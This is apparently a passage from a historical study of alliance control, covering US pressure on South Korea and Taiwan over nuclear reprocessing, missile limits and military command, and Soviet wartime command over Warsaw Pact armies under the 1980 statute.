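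In the same month, South Korea set up two weapons agencies, whose work included considering whether to build nuclear weapons. Lanoszka concludes that the withdrawal of American troops led Park to seek them. He has no document that proves this, but the circumstantial evidence is good. North Korea had been making threats for years without prompting a nuclear programme. The number of American nuclear weapons in South Korea stayed about the same while the troops left, so Park seems to have cared more about the troops than about those weapons.

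Events other than the American troop withdrawal may have contributed to Park's pursuit of nuclear weapons. According to a declassified 1978 CIA report examined in Hayes and Moon (2011), *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, Park authorised work on a weapon design only in December 1974. Until then the design effort had consisted of one physicist and an explosives technician. By 1974 Nixon had opened relations with China without consulting Seoul, and the American position in Vietnam was collapsing. The withdrawal probably started Park's search for an alternative to American protection, and these later events gave him reason to continue it.

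### The French reprocessing plant

Ordinary power reactors run on uranium that can't be used in a bomb. As a reactor operates, some of the uranium turns into plutonium, which can be used in one, but the plutonium stays mixed into spent fuel so radioactive that people can handle it only behind heavy shielding. A reprocessing plant cuts up the spent fuel, dissolves it in acid and separates the plutonium chemically. Power companies can make new fuel from that plutonium, so a plant may have an innocent purpose. But a government that already has reactors and wants a bomb needs few other things as much. In the mid-1970s, the State Department cautioned that bomb designs could use ordinary reactor-grade plutonium, according to the National Security Archive's *New Documents on the Secret U.S.-South Korean Nuclear Controversy, 1975-1976*.

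South Korea was negotiating to buy a small reprocessing plant from the French company Saint-Gobain. During 1974, American diplomats pieced together evidence of South Korea's nuclear weapons programme. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr 2017) reproduces many of their telegrams. In July the embassy in Seoul reported only a "visceral feeling" that senior defence planners wanted nuclear weapons. By November Secretary of State Henry Kissinger had a report that Park had told Korean journalists he wanted bombs by 1977. American intelligence agencies first estimated that South Korea could have a bomb by 1980, then revised this to within ten years.

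In a telegram to the embassy, cleared by the National Security Council (1975) in March of that year, Washington attributed the programme partly to "lessened" South Korean confidence in the American commitment and Park's resulting wish to depend less on American forces. It still aimed to obstruct any South Korean bomb or delivery system "to the fullest possible extent", and proposed withholding sensitive technology even where Seoul had a plausible civilian reason for wanting it.

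The American argument rested on how South Korea's neighbours would react. *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott*, written for Kissinger by two National Security Council staff members in July 1975, predicted that other governments would take a reprocessing plant as proof of a weapons programme. North Korea would press its allies for the same capability, China and the Soviet Union might see a threat to their own territory, and Japan might decide to build a bomb too. The March telegram had also said that Moscow or Beijing might promise North Korea nuclear support in a war. The fear about Japan had some basis. When an American official briefed a Japanese diplomat on the French plant that autumn, the diplomat replied that a South Korean bomb would pose a "serious problem" for his country.

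The documents contain less about entrapment, but American officials had reason to worry about it. Park wanted automatic retaliation in 1968, and according to the November 1974 report he told an industrial conference that he wanted long-range missiles to respond to North Korean provocations. A South Korean president with nuclear missiles could have turned a border raid into a nuclear crisis while some 40,000 American soldiers were in the country.

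Washington approached the suppliers before it approached Seoul. Canada, which was selling South Korea a power reactor, made ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty a condition of the sale, and Park met it in April 1975. The United States also claimed that an existing nuclear agreement let it veto the reprocessing of fuel from American-built reactors. South Korea accepted this reading, although Lodal and Elliott privately called it "tortured". The French said that reprocessing sales earned little money and that they would not object to cancelling the sale if someone repaid Saint-Gobain's costs of about $4 million.

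South Korea was the hardest to persuade. In the late summer and autumn of 1975, its ministers repeatedly told the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, that they would not cancel the reprocessing plant. They said it was for training and research, and that Japan was buying a much larger one from France without having ratified the treaty. American officials answered that Japan had a far bigger nuclear industry and had planned its plant years earlier, when reprocessing looked more profitable. Sneider added that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. He reported to Washington that the difference in treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw".

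South Korea's ambassador in Washington, Hahm Pyong-choon, also argued that the plant was too small to matter. Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll replied that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of continuous operation, roughly enough for three Nagasaki-type bombs. Hahm conceded that the point was "devastating" and that South Korea might have to cancel the plant if the United States insisted.

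A South Korean official offered to open the plant to American inspectors as well as international ones. Myron Kratzer of the State Department answered that his government objected mainly to a "plutonium facility physically present" in South Korea, rather than to the quality of the inspections. Washington would consider a plant shared by several East Asian countries, but made no promise about where it would be. In the terms of the first section, this looks like a guarantor trying to stop the spread of a weapon, since one mainly interested in influence might have accepted a South Korean plant with American inspectors. The distinction is imperfect, because a government can expel inspectors and keep the plant.

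### Threats and reassurance

South Korea's need for electricity gave Washington its best means of pressure. Rapid industrial growth had raised the share of energy the country imported from less than a tenth to more than half by the early 1970s. It wanted nuclear power stations, and the U.S. Export-Import Bank was to provide $249 million in credits for the second, Kori 2. Members of Congress objected to the loan if South Korea went ahead with reprocessing, so Sneider could present the threat to block it as a warning about what Congress would do.

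Sneider also asked a South Korean official whether South Korea was prepared to jeopardise its "vital partnership" with the United States, in politics and security as well as science. Kissinger had hesitated over the campaign, and his officials wondered whether he thought it put too much pressure on a nervous ally. On 2 December 1975 Kissinger chose "strengthened opposition". By 14 January 1976 Sneider was reporting progress, according to a cable in the records of the US Department of State (1976), and South Korea ended the talks with France that month. History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions* reports that Kissinger later agreed with Canada's foreign minister that together they had delivered a "knockout blow".

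The weapons programme continued after the French deal ended. *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon 2008) reports that South Korean foreign ministry papers suggest Park dropped his nuclear ambitions in early 1976. The CIA dated the suspension of Project 890, which covered warheads and missiles, to December 1976.

Historians disagree about whether Washington threatened to end the alliance. Hayes and Moon write that it did. Lanoszka found no document containing an explicit threat, and notes that the most dramatic accounts come from interviews decades later. He gives more weight to a note by the British ambassador in Seoul. Sneider had told the ambassador about his orders to warn Park that the United States would cut off economic aid and remove its nuclear weapons. Some records of the key meetings were still secret when Burr published his collection, so evidence of an explicit threat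 may still emerge. But Sneider's question about the "vital partnership" was already close to a threat, and South Korea, with a stronger enemy on its border, could understand what he meant.

American officials were also reassuring Park. President Ford had told him in November 1974 that American troops would stay where they were, and Kissinger later stopped the Pentagon from making further changes to them. In August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two American officers supervising the cutting of a poplar tree in the demilitarised zone. The United States sent bombers and warships to the area and a convoy of troops to cut the tree down. Hayes and Moon think this show of force impressed Park and helped persuade him to suspend the programme. They also report a simpler reason, which is that, according to the CIA, the project's scientists had made little progress and Park saw no immediate need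 for a bomb.

As in West Germany, a threat to leave worked only if the dependent believed that the guarantor would stay in return for compliance. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a dependent sees a 10 per cent chance of its guarantor leaving if it stops its nuclear programme and a 60 per cent chance if it continues. Continuing adds 50 percentage points to the risk. If the guarantor already seems to be leaving, and the chances are 90 and 100 per cent, continuing adds only 10 points, so the same threat gives the dependent less reason to stop.

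President Carter came close to that second case. In his 1976 campaign he had promised to remove American troops from South Korea, partly because he disliked supporting Park's dictatorship. In May 1977 he ordered all the ground forces out by 1982. He also recommended telling Park that any move to produce nuclear weapons would end the security relationship. Lanoszka calls this threat vacuous, since Carter was already withdrawing much of what he threatened to take away.

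*Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* quotes a June 1975 *Washington Post* interview in which Park said South Korea would have to develop nuclear weapons if it lost the American nuclear umbrella. In 1977 South Korean officials and newspapers began discussing the idea openly, which the CIA interpreted partly as an attempt to make Carter reconsider. The CIA's 1978 report found no evidence that South Korea was designing a weapon or trying to buy a reprocessing plant, but some nuclear scientists wanted to keep the option open. Missile work had resumed in September 1977. Lanoszka suspects that Park was also pursuing nuclear research more discreetly, which is possible but hard to prove.

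Carter's generals, diplomats and much of Congress opposed the withdrawal. History News Network's *Carter documents show how the US reacted* reports that when Carter met Park in June 1979, Park answered criticism of his repression by asking Carter to imagine dozens of Soviet divisions in Baltimore. Carter abandoned the plan that year, after withdrawing about 1,500 soldiers. In October, Park's intelligence chief shot him dead. The next military ruler, Chun Doo-hwan, wanted President Reagan's support and cut back the nuclear institute in 1981, but South Korean scientists carried out undeclared plutonium experiments in the early 1980s.

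South Korea did not restart its nuclear weapons programme when the United States removed all its nuclear weapons from the country in 1991, although some of Park's officials had feared losing the American nuclear presence. Most American troops stayed, which supports Lanoszka's view that troops provide much of the reassurance. The Soviet collapse and South Korea's economic lead over the North also made abandonment less frightening.

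In January 2023, President Yoon Suk-yeol said that South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if the North Korean threat worsened. In April, the United States agreed to consult South Korea regularly about nuclear planning, much as it had offered West Germany a seat on a planning committee in the 1960s, and Yoon reaffirmed his country's commitment to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States made no public threat this time, but South Korean leaders already knew that a nuclear programme could disrupt their trade and supply of reactor fuel.

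### Taiwan, with and without a treaty

Taiwan had a stronger reason than most countries to want nuclear weapons because China, which claims the island, tested its first in October 1964. Taiwan's government then began exploring a weapon of its own. In 1969 it bought a research reactor from Canada, of the same type that later produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test. Its nuclear institute then built a small reprocessing laboratory.

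American pressure became intense in 1976, after reports that Taiwan was secretly separating plutonium. That September Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised that his government would not reprocess fuel. Washington was not satisfied, and in 1977 it made Taiwan dismantle the laboratory and stop the reactor for a time. In 1978 it confronted Chiang again, this time over suspected research on uranium enrichment. Taiwan could not easily refuse American demands because it relied on American companies for its power reactors, on the American government for the enriched uranium to fuel them, and on both for most of its weapons.

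These demands came as the United States was preparing to recognise the government in Beijing. In December 1978 Carter announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan, which expired on 1 January 1980. The American Taiwan Relations Act then provided for the sale of defensive arms but contained no promise to fight. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues treat Taiwan as a leading example of a client that lost its alliance but kept receiving American arms.

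By the mid-1980s Taiwanese scientists had secretly resumed work on what they would need to build a bomb quickly. One of them, Chang Hsien-yi, was deputy director of the nuclear institute and a CIA informant. In January 1988 the CIA helped him and his family leave for the United States. Chiang, by then president, died the same month, and American officials took Chang's evidence to Chiang's successor, Lee Teng-hui. Taiwan shut the research reactor down for good and let Americans oversee the end of the programme.

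The United States could still stop Taiwan from building a nuclear bomb years after it had given up its obligation to defend the island. Gerzhoy's theory, in which the guarantor threatens to withdraw its protection, explains only part of this, because Washington no longer had a treaty to cancel. It could still refuse to supply weapons and reactor fuel, and leave Taiwan unsure whether American forces would help in a war. The Taiwanese case in 1988 supports Lanoszka's argument that economic and technological dependence is usually a guarantor's best means of stopping a nuclear programme.

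A Taiwanese nationalist could fairly object that the United States had taken away both its promise of defense and the nuclear weapon that might have replaced it. The United States answered that the weapon would have made war more likely. Beijing had long indicated that a Taiwanese bomb could be grounds for attack, and it might have attacked before Taiwan had enough weapons to deter it. Chang has since said that he feared provoking China. The United States also still risked entrapment after the treaty ended, because an American president would have found it hard to stand aside while China attacked.

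Lanoszka doubts Miller's suggestion that these two cases gave Washington a reputation for punishing nuclear programmes, because the pressure on both governments was mostly quiet and both returned to suspicious activities afterwards. But other governments could have noticed the pressure, since Ford named South Korea and Taiwan in a public speech in October 1976 as places where the United States had stopped reprocessing.

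### The 180-kilometre ceiling

Washington also limited South Korea's conventional missiles, which a general refusal to let allies have nuclear weapons cannot explain. In 1974 Park ordered his Agency for Defense Development to build a missile based on the Nike Hercules, an American anti-aircraft weapon that could also hit targets on the ground. The Nike Hercules could already reach Pyongyang from just south of the border, but the agency wanted a range of about 350 kilometres, enough to reach industrial cities farther north. By mid-1976 more than 250 people were working on the project.

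The agency needed American technology, particularly for the propellant, and American officials used that need to limit South Korea's missiles. According to Hayes and Moon, South Korea had to agree in the mid-1970s that its missiles would fly no farther than 180 kilometres and carry a warhead of no more than 440 kilograms. Most accounts date the formal ceiling to 1979, when South Korea's defence minister accepted it in a letter to the American commander. That ceiling set the warhead limit at 500 kilograms.

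A guarantor that controls supplies can slow a determined dependent, but the dependent learns to find other sources. The agency had meanwhile bought propellant manufacturing technology in France after the United States refused to let it have a Lockheed plant. It also avoided using American technology to improve the missile's tracking radar, for fear of exposing the project.

The missile limit is harder to judge than the ban on reprocessing because it had two plausible purposes. The CIA reported that South Korean thinking about nuclear weapons had focused on missiles from the beginning, so limiting missiles also limited the nuclear weapons effort. But a range of 180 kilometres was enough to threaten Pyongyang from near the border and too short to strike most of North Korea or anything in China. That would suit a guarantor that wanted South Korea to be able to defend itself but not to widen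 a war.

| Year | Longest range allowed | Heaviest warhead at that range |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 180 km | 500 kg |
| 2001 | 300 km | 500 kg |
| 2012 | 800 km | 500 kg |
| 2017 | 800 km | No limit |
| 2021 | No limit | No limit |

Most of the increases followed advances in North Korea's missiles. The first came after North Korea launched a rocket over Japan in 1998, and the 2017 change came during a year of North Korean nuclear and long-range missile tests. The 800-kilometre range let South Korea hit any part of North Korea from bases well to the south, but a missile fired from near Seoul would still fall short of Beijing and Tokyo. Presidents Joe Biden and Moon Jae-in ended the limits in May 2021, when Washington had become much more concerned about China.

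Alliance control theory explains most of this history by the growing North Korean threat. The theory also implies that Washington should have become warier as South Korea grew much richer between 1979 and 2021, but the threat seems to have mattered more. It probably also helped that by 2021 South Korea had been a democracy for more than thirty years and had never fired a missile at anyone.

### Command of the South Korean army

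In July 1950, three weeks after the North invaded, President Syngman Rhee placed South Korea's forces under the American general Douglas MacArthur for as long as the hostilities lasted. The fighting stopped in 1953, but the United States kept operational control, the authority to direct the forces in exercises or war. This restrained South Korea as well as protecting it, because Rhee had opposed the armistice and talked of marching north to reunify the country.

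American command could make it difficult for South Korea to start a long war, because the South Korean army depended on American fuel and ammunition. It was much less useful for controlling what the army did at home. Park took power in 1961 with troops who moved without the American commander's permission, and in December 1979 Chun's allies brought soldiers to Seoul from near the border, also without permission.

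In 1978 the United States and South Korea created the Combined Forces Command, with an American general in charge and a South Korean deputy. The commander answers to both governments, which makes the arrangement far less one-sided than Soviet wartime command over the Warsaw Pact. Hayes and Moon consider the new command an important reason Park gave up his nuclear ambitions, because it ensured that Americans would be involved in a war from the start. Park had suspended Project 890 two years earlier, so the command cannot have caused that decision, but it may have helped keep him from reviving the project.

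South Korea recovered peacetime control of its forces in December 1994. Its generals now run daily operations and respond to border incidents, but the combined U.S.-South Korean command would take over most of the forces in a war. Washington still has influence early in a crisis. After North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong island in 2010, killing four people, American leaders spent days talking Seoul out of retaliating with both aircraft and artillery. Robert Gates, then defense secretary, later described the original plans as disproportionately aggressive.

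The long delay in returning wartime control to South Korea came more from South Korean requests than from American reluctance to give up command. President Roh Moo-hyun sought control as a matter of sovereignty, and the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, was willing to hand it over sooner than Roh wanted. In 2007 the two governments settled on April 2012, but Roh's conservative successors asked for more time. After a torpedo sank a South Korean warship in March 2010, the allies moved the date to December 2015, and in 2014 they dropped it. They agreed instead that South Korea would take command once it could lead the combined defence and deal with the early stages of a North Korean nuclear attack, and once the region was secure enough.

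South Korean conservatives feared that an American president could more easily call home a general who no longer commanded the defence. European governments wanted an American commander in 1950 for similar reasons. The delay also benefited Washington, which now has a say in whether South Korea has met the conditions. The requirement that the region be secure is especially open-ended, because North Korea can prevent it from being met. A dependent that asked for a delay may therefore need the guarantor's agreement to end it.

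President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in June 2025, wants the transfer of wartime command completed before his term ends in 2030. That November the two defence ministers agreed to seek certification in 2026 of the headquarters that a South Korean general would eventually lead. Certification is a step towards the transfer but does not itself change who commands. At present an American would command the combined force in wartime, although South Korea has about 450,000 troops and the United States has 28,500 in the country. After the transfer, a South Korean would command with an American deputy, and both countries' forces would remain under a single headquarters.

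### Submarines and enrichment since 2025

In October 2025 Lee asked President Trump to let South Korea have fuel for nuclear-powered submarines, which he said his navy needed to follow North Korean and Chinese submarines. Nuclear-powered submarines can stay underwater for months, whereas diesel-electric ones must regularly come near the surface to recharge. Trump agreed within a day but said a shipyard in Philadelphia would build the vessel. South Korean officials wanted to build it in South Korea.

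A joint fact sheet of 14 November recorded American approval for the submarines and a promise to work on ways of obtaining their fuel. It also recorded American support for a process leading to civil uranium enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, which Washington had worked hard to stop fifty years before. In the same document, South Korea promised to raise defence spending to 3.5 per cent of national income as soon as possible and to buy $25 billion of American weapons by 2030.

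A 2015 nuclear cooperation agreement, which replaced the one Sneider had invoked, had already loosened the limits on reprocessing. *Expanding US-ROK Nuclear Cooperation* (Park Robyug, 2025) calls it a "paradigm shift" from the one-sided terms of 1974. The new agreement recognised South Korean research into pyroprocessing, a method that leaves the plutonium mixed with other elements, and allowed South Korea to send spent fuel abroad for reprocessing. It also opened a path to enriching uranium to below 20 per cent, far short of the level usual in weapons, but only if the United States agreed in writing.

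The fact sheet did not remove that requirement. The 2015 agreement runs until 2035 unless the two governments replace it. It also bars military use of the nuclear material it covers, so the submarines need a separate arrangement. Even if the governments agree on one quickly, South Korea does not expect to have any of the submarines in service before the second half of the 2030s.

American critics raise much the same objections as Lodal and Elliott did in 1975. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can be modified to make bomb material, and Japan and China would both notice. Polls regularly find that about 70 per cent of South Koreans want their own nuclear weapons, so the suspicion would have some basis. South Korea's defenders reply that it runs more than two dozen reactors and buys all their enriched uranium abroad, some of it from Russia, so it now has a commercial reason to enrich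 uranium that it did not have in Park's time. They also point out that Japan has had enrichment and reprocessing for decades without building a bomb, the comparison that Seoul made to Sneider.

A South Korean submarine running on American fuel would be an integrated capability. South Koreans would command it, but they would depend on the United States for new fuel, perhaps every ten years if the reactor used uranium enriched to below 20 per cent. A South Korean enrichment plant could end that dependence. An American government worried mainly about nuclear weapons could allow the plant under strict inspection or insist on joint ownership. If the United States supplied fuel indefinitely but kept finding reasons to delay even a jointly owned plant, a wish to keep South Korea as a dependent customer would explain this better than fear of a bomb.

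## Soviet command over the armies of the Warsaw Pact

The Soviet Union wanted its East European allies to have large armies, and it intended to command them itself in a war. It formed the Warsaw Pact in 1955 with Albania, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary, Poland and Romania. All the members were officially equal. In March 1980 five of the allies secretly signed a statute that would place their forces under a Soviet headquarters before any fighting started. Romania refused to sign, and Albania had already left the Pact.

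### From a staff exercise to a peacetime statute

Moscow planned to use East European troops under Soviet command before the Warsaw Pact existed. In a 1950 staff exercise, a Polish army of five divisions served under a Soviet front (a group of armies) assigned to occupy Denmark. Johnson's source for this, in *Soviet Control of East European Military Forces*, is a letter he received sixty years later from a Polish colonel who had taken part. The 1955 treaty led to a joint command in Moscow, but Johnson says this command existed largely on paper until the 1960s.

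At a meeting in Budapest on 17 March 1969, the Political Consultative Committee gave the joint command a proper structure. The committee was the alliance's highest body, where party leaders and heads of government met. Hungary's leader, János Kádár, opened the session (Wilson Center, *Stenographic Transcript of the Meeting of the Political Consultative Committee*, 1969).

The Warsaw Pact's main military statute applied only in peacetime. According to the translation in the CIA's *Statute on the Combined Armed Forces and Combined Command* (1978), the troops each country assigned to the alliance stayed "in direct subordination" to its own defence minister. The alliance's commander-in-chief could come from any member state. He could give "orders (recommendations)" to raise the troops' readiness, but only to carry out decisions by the governments or the Political Consultative Committee. The wording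 "orders (recommendations)" was a concession to East European general staffs, who disliked the idea of an outsider putting their soldiers on alert. The drafters left wartime command to a "special Statute", which the allies did not sign for another eleven years.

Johnson thinks the 1969 arrangements gave East European officers more of a voice than they had had before. Their influence was still small. Only Soviet officers ever served as commander-in-chief or chief of staff, and the CIA's *The Soviet Union's Control of the Warsaw Pact Forces* (1983) reports that they also headed every major section of the joint staff. It adds that a Czechoslovak officer in the communications directorate could work on Czechoslovak matters but could not see the Polish or East German papers, so only Soviet officers saw the combined plans. About 16 officers in the Polish military had access to Poland's own war plans.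 An ally that knew only its own part could not judge the whole plan or easily prepare to fight without it.

The allies resisted Soviet demands for money more successfully. For the years 1981 to 1985, the Soviet Union asked Poland to raise its spending on the forces concerned by 200 per cent. The Poles bargained this down to about 34 per cent, and the CIA doubted that they would spend even that much. Like the United States in NATO, the Soviet Union pressed its allies to contribute more and often failed to get it. It would not have made these demands if it had simply wanted weak allies.

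Soviet officers publicly described this arrangement as cooperation between equals. Marshal Viktor Kulikov, the alliance's commander-in-chief, wrote in a 1982 booklet that it rested on the "complete equality and sovereignty" of its members. A little over a year later, Kádár told the American ambassador that the alliance "is a single army" and that in a crisis no national authority could come between the Soviet General Staff and the staffs of the allied armies.

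The two were talking about Hungary's independence, and Kádár, who had ruled since Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, may have wanted the Americans not to expect too much of him. But few leaders would volunteer that they did not control their own army, and he had signed the document that took that control away.

### What would pass to Moscow

The wartime statute took effect on 18 March 1980, and six weeks later the allies that had signed it appointed the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, supreme commander. The statute, given in full in the CIA's *Ratification of the Wartime Statute on the Warsaw Pact Armed Forces* (1980), made the Soviet General Staff the headquarters of a Supreme High Command for the whole alliance. Two theatre commands would sit below this command, one for the west and one for the southwest of the alliance's front in Europe, each under a commander with "absolute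 authority" over the forces assigned to him.

| | In peacetime, under the 1969 statute | In wartime, under the 1980 statute |
|---|---|---|
| Command of the forces set aside for the alliance | National defence ministers | Soviet Supreme High Command and its theatre commands |
| Size of those forces | National governments, on the commander-in-chief's advice | The Soviet and theatre commands, "in coordination with" governments |
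| Navies | National defence ministers | Combined Baltic and Black Sea fleets, each under the local Soviet fleet commander |
| Air defence | A joint system in which each country's units protect its own territory | The same system, but a theatre commander can move units abroad |
| Stockpiles | Defence ministers build up reserves | The alliance's reserves can pass to the theatre commands on Soviet instructions |
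| Political officers, who look after soldiers' loyalty | National armies and parties | National parties still direct them, but Soviet orders apply as well |

National governments would have to replace losses, supply their troops and ensure that those troops carried out Soviet decisions. The CIA's 1983 assessment says this reduced the governments to a base for mobilisation and support.

Each country kept some troops out of the forces it allocated to the alliance, such as the Polish forces that guarded the country's interior, and Moscow needed the government's agreement to use them. But in wartime the Supreme High Command could change the number of allocated troops, so it could take command of a country's remaining soldiers by adding them to the allocated forces. The statute required it to coordinate such changes with the government concerned but did not specify what would happen if the government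 objected.

In some places, the statute is milder than the CIA's summary of it. According to the summary, new political directorates would take "full control" of political work in wartime. Under the statute, each country's communist party would keep directing that work in its own units, and the allies would supply deputies to the new directorates. Polish generals would also still lead Polish divisions under Soviet orders, so the Soviet Union had no need to replace national commanders.

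The statute was vaguest about when command would pass. It would pass when the member states found it necessary, or at once if an enemy attacked by surprise. A staff exercise in May 1979, when the statute was still a draft, showed how this might work. Soviet officers never told their allies when the Supreme High Command had been formed, but Polish officers worked out that it must have been authorised about 30 days before the simulated war. The theatre headquarters expanded to wartime strength 26 days before the war, and Moscow took direct command of the allied troops 13 days later.

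The Polish officers then had to tell their own leaders about the exercise. They could not bring themselves to write that the Soviet Union had left those leaders out, so they invented a role for the Political Consultative Committee. When they asked Moscow how the process was supposed to work, Moscow refused to say.

An ally that lost command of its army two weeks before a war would find it very hard to stay out. The dependents therefore had much more reason to worry about entrapment than the guarantor did, the reverse of what alliance scholars usually expect. CIA analysts disagreed about how much say allied leaders would keep. Some thought that once the Soviet commands were active, those leaders would have no practical way to countermand their orders. Others expected Moscow to involve allied leaders in the final decision, if only to reassure itself, and thought that some East European commanders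 might wait to hear from their own governments before going into battle.

### How Kulikov got five signatures

Kulikov negotiated with each defence minister separately during 1979, which kept the allies from finding out how much they agreed. The allies wanted a national representative at the Supreme High Command, with the rank of minister and a part in its decisions. The Soviet side offered a liaison officer. When the allies persisted, the next draft left the post out. Kulikov told Poland's defence minister, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, that everyone else had agreed to drop it, so Jaruzelski agreed too. The Polish General Staff later learned that the other staffs had been at least as worried as it was.

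The Polish General Staff also pointed out that the statute broke the Polish constitution, which left mobilisation to Polish authorities. Jaruzelski sympathised and sent officers to Moscow to argue for changes. Kulikov telephoned Jaruzelski in front of them and berated him, and Jaruzelski gave way during the call.

In December 1979 the defence ministers met in Warsaw to approve the draft statute, with Jaruzelski in the chair. A few days earlier, Soviet officers had thrown away the speaking notes his staff had prepared and written new ones, with replies to whatever the other ministers might say. At the meeting he praised the statute and declared that it did not violate anyone's sovereignty.

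Much of this evidence probably comes from Colonel Ryszard Kukliński, an officer on the Polish General Staff who passed documents to the CIA for years before he fled Poland in 1981. Johnson presumes that he supplied many of the papers about the statute. Les Griggs, an American army intelligence officer, recalls in the CIA's *Wartime Statutes* that he and his colleagues gradually realised that the best reports came from a single person.

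Kukliński's evidence about the text of the statute is solid, since a German translation has been found in the East German archives. His account of how Kulikov behaved is harder to check. He had come to hate Soviet control, and he saw the negotiations from Warsaw, so he may have given Polish objections more attention than Czechoslovak or Bulgarian ones. But he could hardly have invented the outcome. The Poles objected to several parts of the statute and signed it with none of their main objections met.

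### Romania's refusal

Romania rejected the principle of Soviet command. The CIA's *Romania's Proposed Revisions to the Draft "Statute on the Combined Armed Forces"* (1980) contains Romania's article-by-article counter-draft to the Soviet text. Under the counter-draft, the Political Consultative Committee, where Romania had a veto, would become the supreme command, and a multinational staff would replace the Soviet General Staff. Command of each theatre would rotate among the allies, and the chief of staff would have to come from a different army than the commander.

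The Romanians also proposed changes that would have kept their troops at home. Each country's forces would fight as independent formations in their own territory or waters, and each navy would stay under national command. Under the Soviet draft, the allied forces would become "subordinate" to the Supreme High Command, but the Romanians wanted them to "proceed to conduct combined combat actions" instead. A theatre's military council would have needed the consent of an army's own representative to make decisions about that army. The final statute included none of these proposals.

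Several other general staffs privately wanted much the same, according to the CIA, but none was willing to go so far. The Soviet Union bypassed Romania. The Political Consultative Committee needed unanimity, and in November 1978 Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, refused to sign its resolution on the statute. The other six members therefore acted as separate states and sent the final text to governments instead of back to the committee. The version they signed has blank spaces for the Romanian signatures. It also includes Romania's navy in the combined Black Sea fleet and sets Romania's share of the southwestern command's budget at 24.1 per cent, which is larger than Bulgaria's.

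Romania had been loosening its military ties to Moscow for twenty years. In a paper for the Wilson Center, the historian Larry Watts traces much of this to two crises. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Moscow put the allied armies on alert without going through national authorities. Romania stopped sending its officers to train in the Soviet Union because it saw them as a chain of command that bypassed its government. Moscow did the same during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Romania then purged Soviet agents and secretly promised President Kennedy that it would not join an attack on the United States.

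By the late 1970s, Romania was preparing to defend itself alone. *Romania and the Warsaw Pact* (Alexiev, 1979) describes a switch from defending the bloc collectively to a "people's war", in which the whole population would resist an invader. Romania stayed out of the alliance's manoeuvres, allowed no allied troops on its soil and worked to build its own arms industry. Its official doctrine was to defend against any invader, whereas other allies named NATO or the imperialists. In 1983 a Romanian deputy defence minister quoted Ceaușescu as saying that only the country's own party, government and supreme command "can give orders to our army".

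Kukliński argued that Romania's example proved an East European government could say no to Moscow, and that Poland's leaders therefore had a choice. Johnson thinks the comparison is unfair to Poland. Soviet troops had left Romania in 1958, and Soviet planners could fight a war in Europe without it because it lay away from the main route between the Soviet Union and NATO. They could hardly do so without Poland, which had the largest East European army, lay across the supply lines to East Germany, and had a Soviet headquarters at Legnica.

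Johnson convincingly explains what Moscow would tolerate, but not whether Poland could have won better terms. Polish leaders seem never to have tested how far they could go. They might at least have joined the Romanians in demanding a national representative, since every ally wanted one.

Romania, like France, wanted independence before conditions made it safer to pursue. It had campaigned for Soviet troops to leave, so their departure was partly a result of its attitude and also a condition for its later defiance. Ceaușescu later annoyed Moscow in other ways. He criticised the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and in 1982 he opposed an increase in the alliance's defence spending and cut Romania's own, according to a biographical account from the Wilson Center.

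### Planning for war or preventing resistance

In *Soviet Influence in Eastern Europe* (1981), the American political scientist Christopher Jones argues that the Soviet Union organised its allies' forces so that no ally could defend its own territory under its own command. The communist governments of Eastern Europe stayed in line partly because the Soviet army could remove them. A country that had trained its people to fight an occupier, as Yugoslavia had, could make such an intervention long and bloody. Jones thought Moscow feared independent armies like Romania's more than it needed armies like Poland's, so it preferred its allies to train for an attack on Western Europe, in separate units under Soviet generals. Joint exercises also brought Soviet troops into allied countries regularly, including Czechoslovakia a few weeks before the invasion of August 1968.

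Jones worked from published sources, and secret documents later confirmed at least one of his conclusions, that the 1978 meeting had split over a plan to tighten the alliance's command. He had inferred this from the Romanian press, and in its 1983 assessment the CIA quoted him and said he was correct.

The same assessment, however, concludes that the Soviet Union designed the wartime statute to fight a war, and that tighter control in peacetime was at most a side effect. Its best evidence is that Moscow did much the same to its own services at the same time, which could not have been meant to stop them from resisting a Soviet invasion. The General Staff put the Soviet Baltic and Black Sea fleets under the new theatre commands, over the objections of the head of the Soviet navy, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov. It reorganised Soviet air forces and air defences in the same way.

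The timing also suggests that the Soviet Union was not mainly seeking more control in peacetime, since it could have rewritten the 1969 statute to get that. The CIA's *The Draft Statute on the Combined Armed Forces of the Warsaw Pact* (1980) notes that the draft statute built on changes planners had worked out in large exercises since 1969. Its main powers would take effect only when Moscow activated the wartime commands, which it had shown no inclination to do in peacetime.

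But the CIA conceded part of Jones's case. Almost as soon as the allies had ratified the statute, Soviet officers began claiming a right to know about, or take part in, matters that had been purely national. In an intervention, Moscow could also use the new alert system to manage a multinational force like the one that entered Czechoslovakia, and to weaken resistance by sending orders to parts of the target country's own army.

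The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Jones was explaining a system that had developed over twenty-five years and the CIA was explaining one document. Both are consistent with the Soviet rejection of Romania's counter-draft, which would have let each army stay in its own country. Soviet planners could not accept that if they wanted Polish divisions in Denmark or if they feared territorial defence.

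Poland's home forces, which were meant to defend its own territory, are a better test. The statute left them under Polish command unless Warsaw agreed otherwise or Moscow enlarged the pool of forces assigned to Soviet command. If Moscow's overriding aim had been to prevent territorial defence, it should have taken over these troops first. But they were lightly armed, and part of their job was to protect the roads and railways that Soviet armies would use on their way west. Jones could therefore answer that Moscow allowed territorial troops only where they served its own plans.

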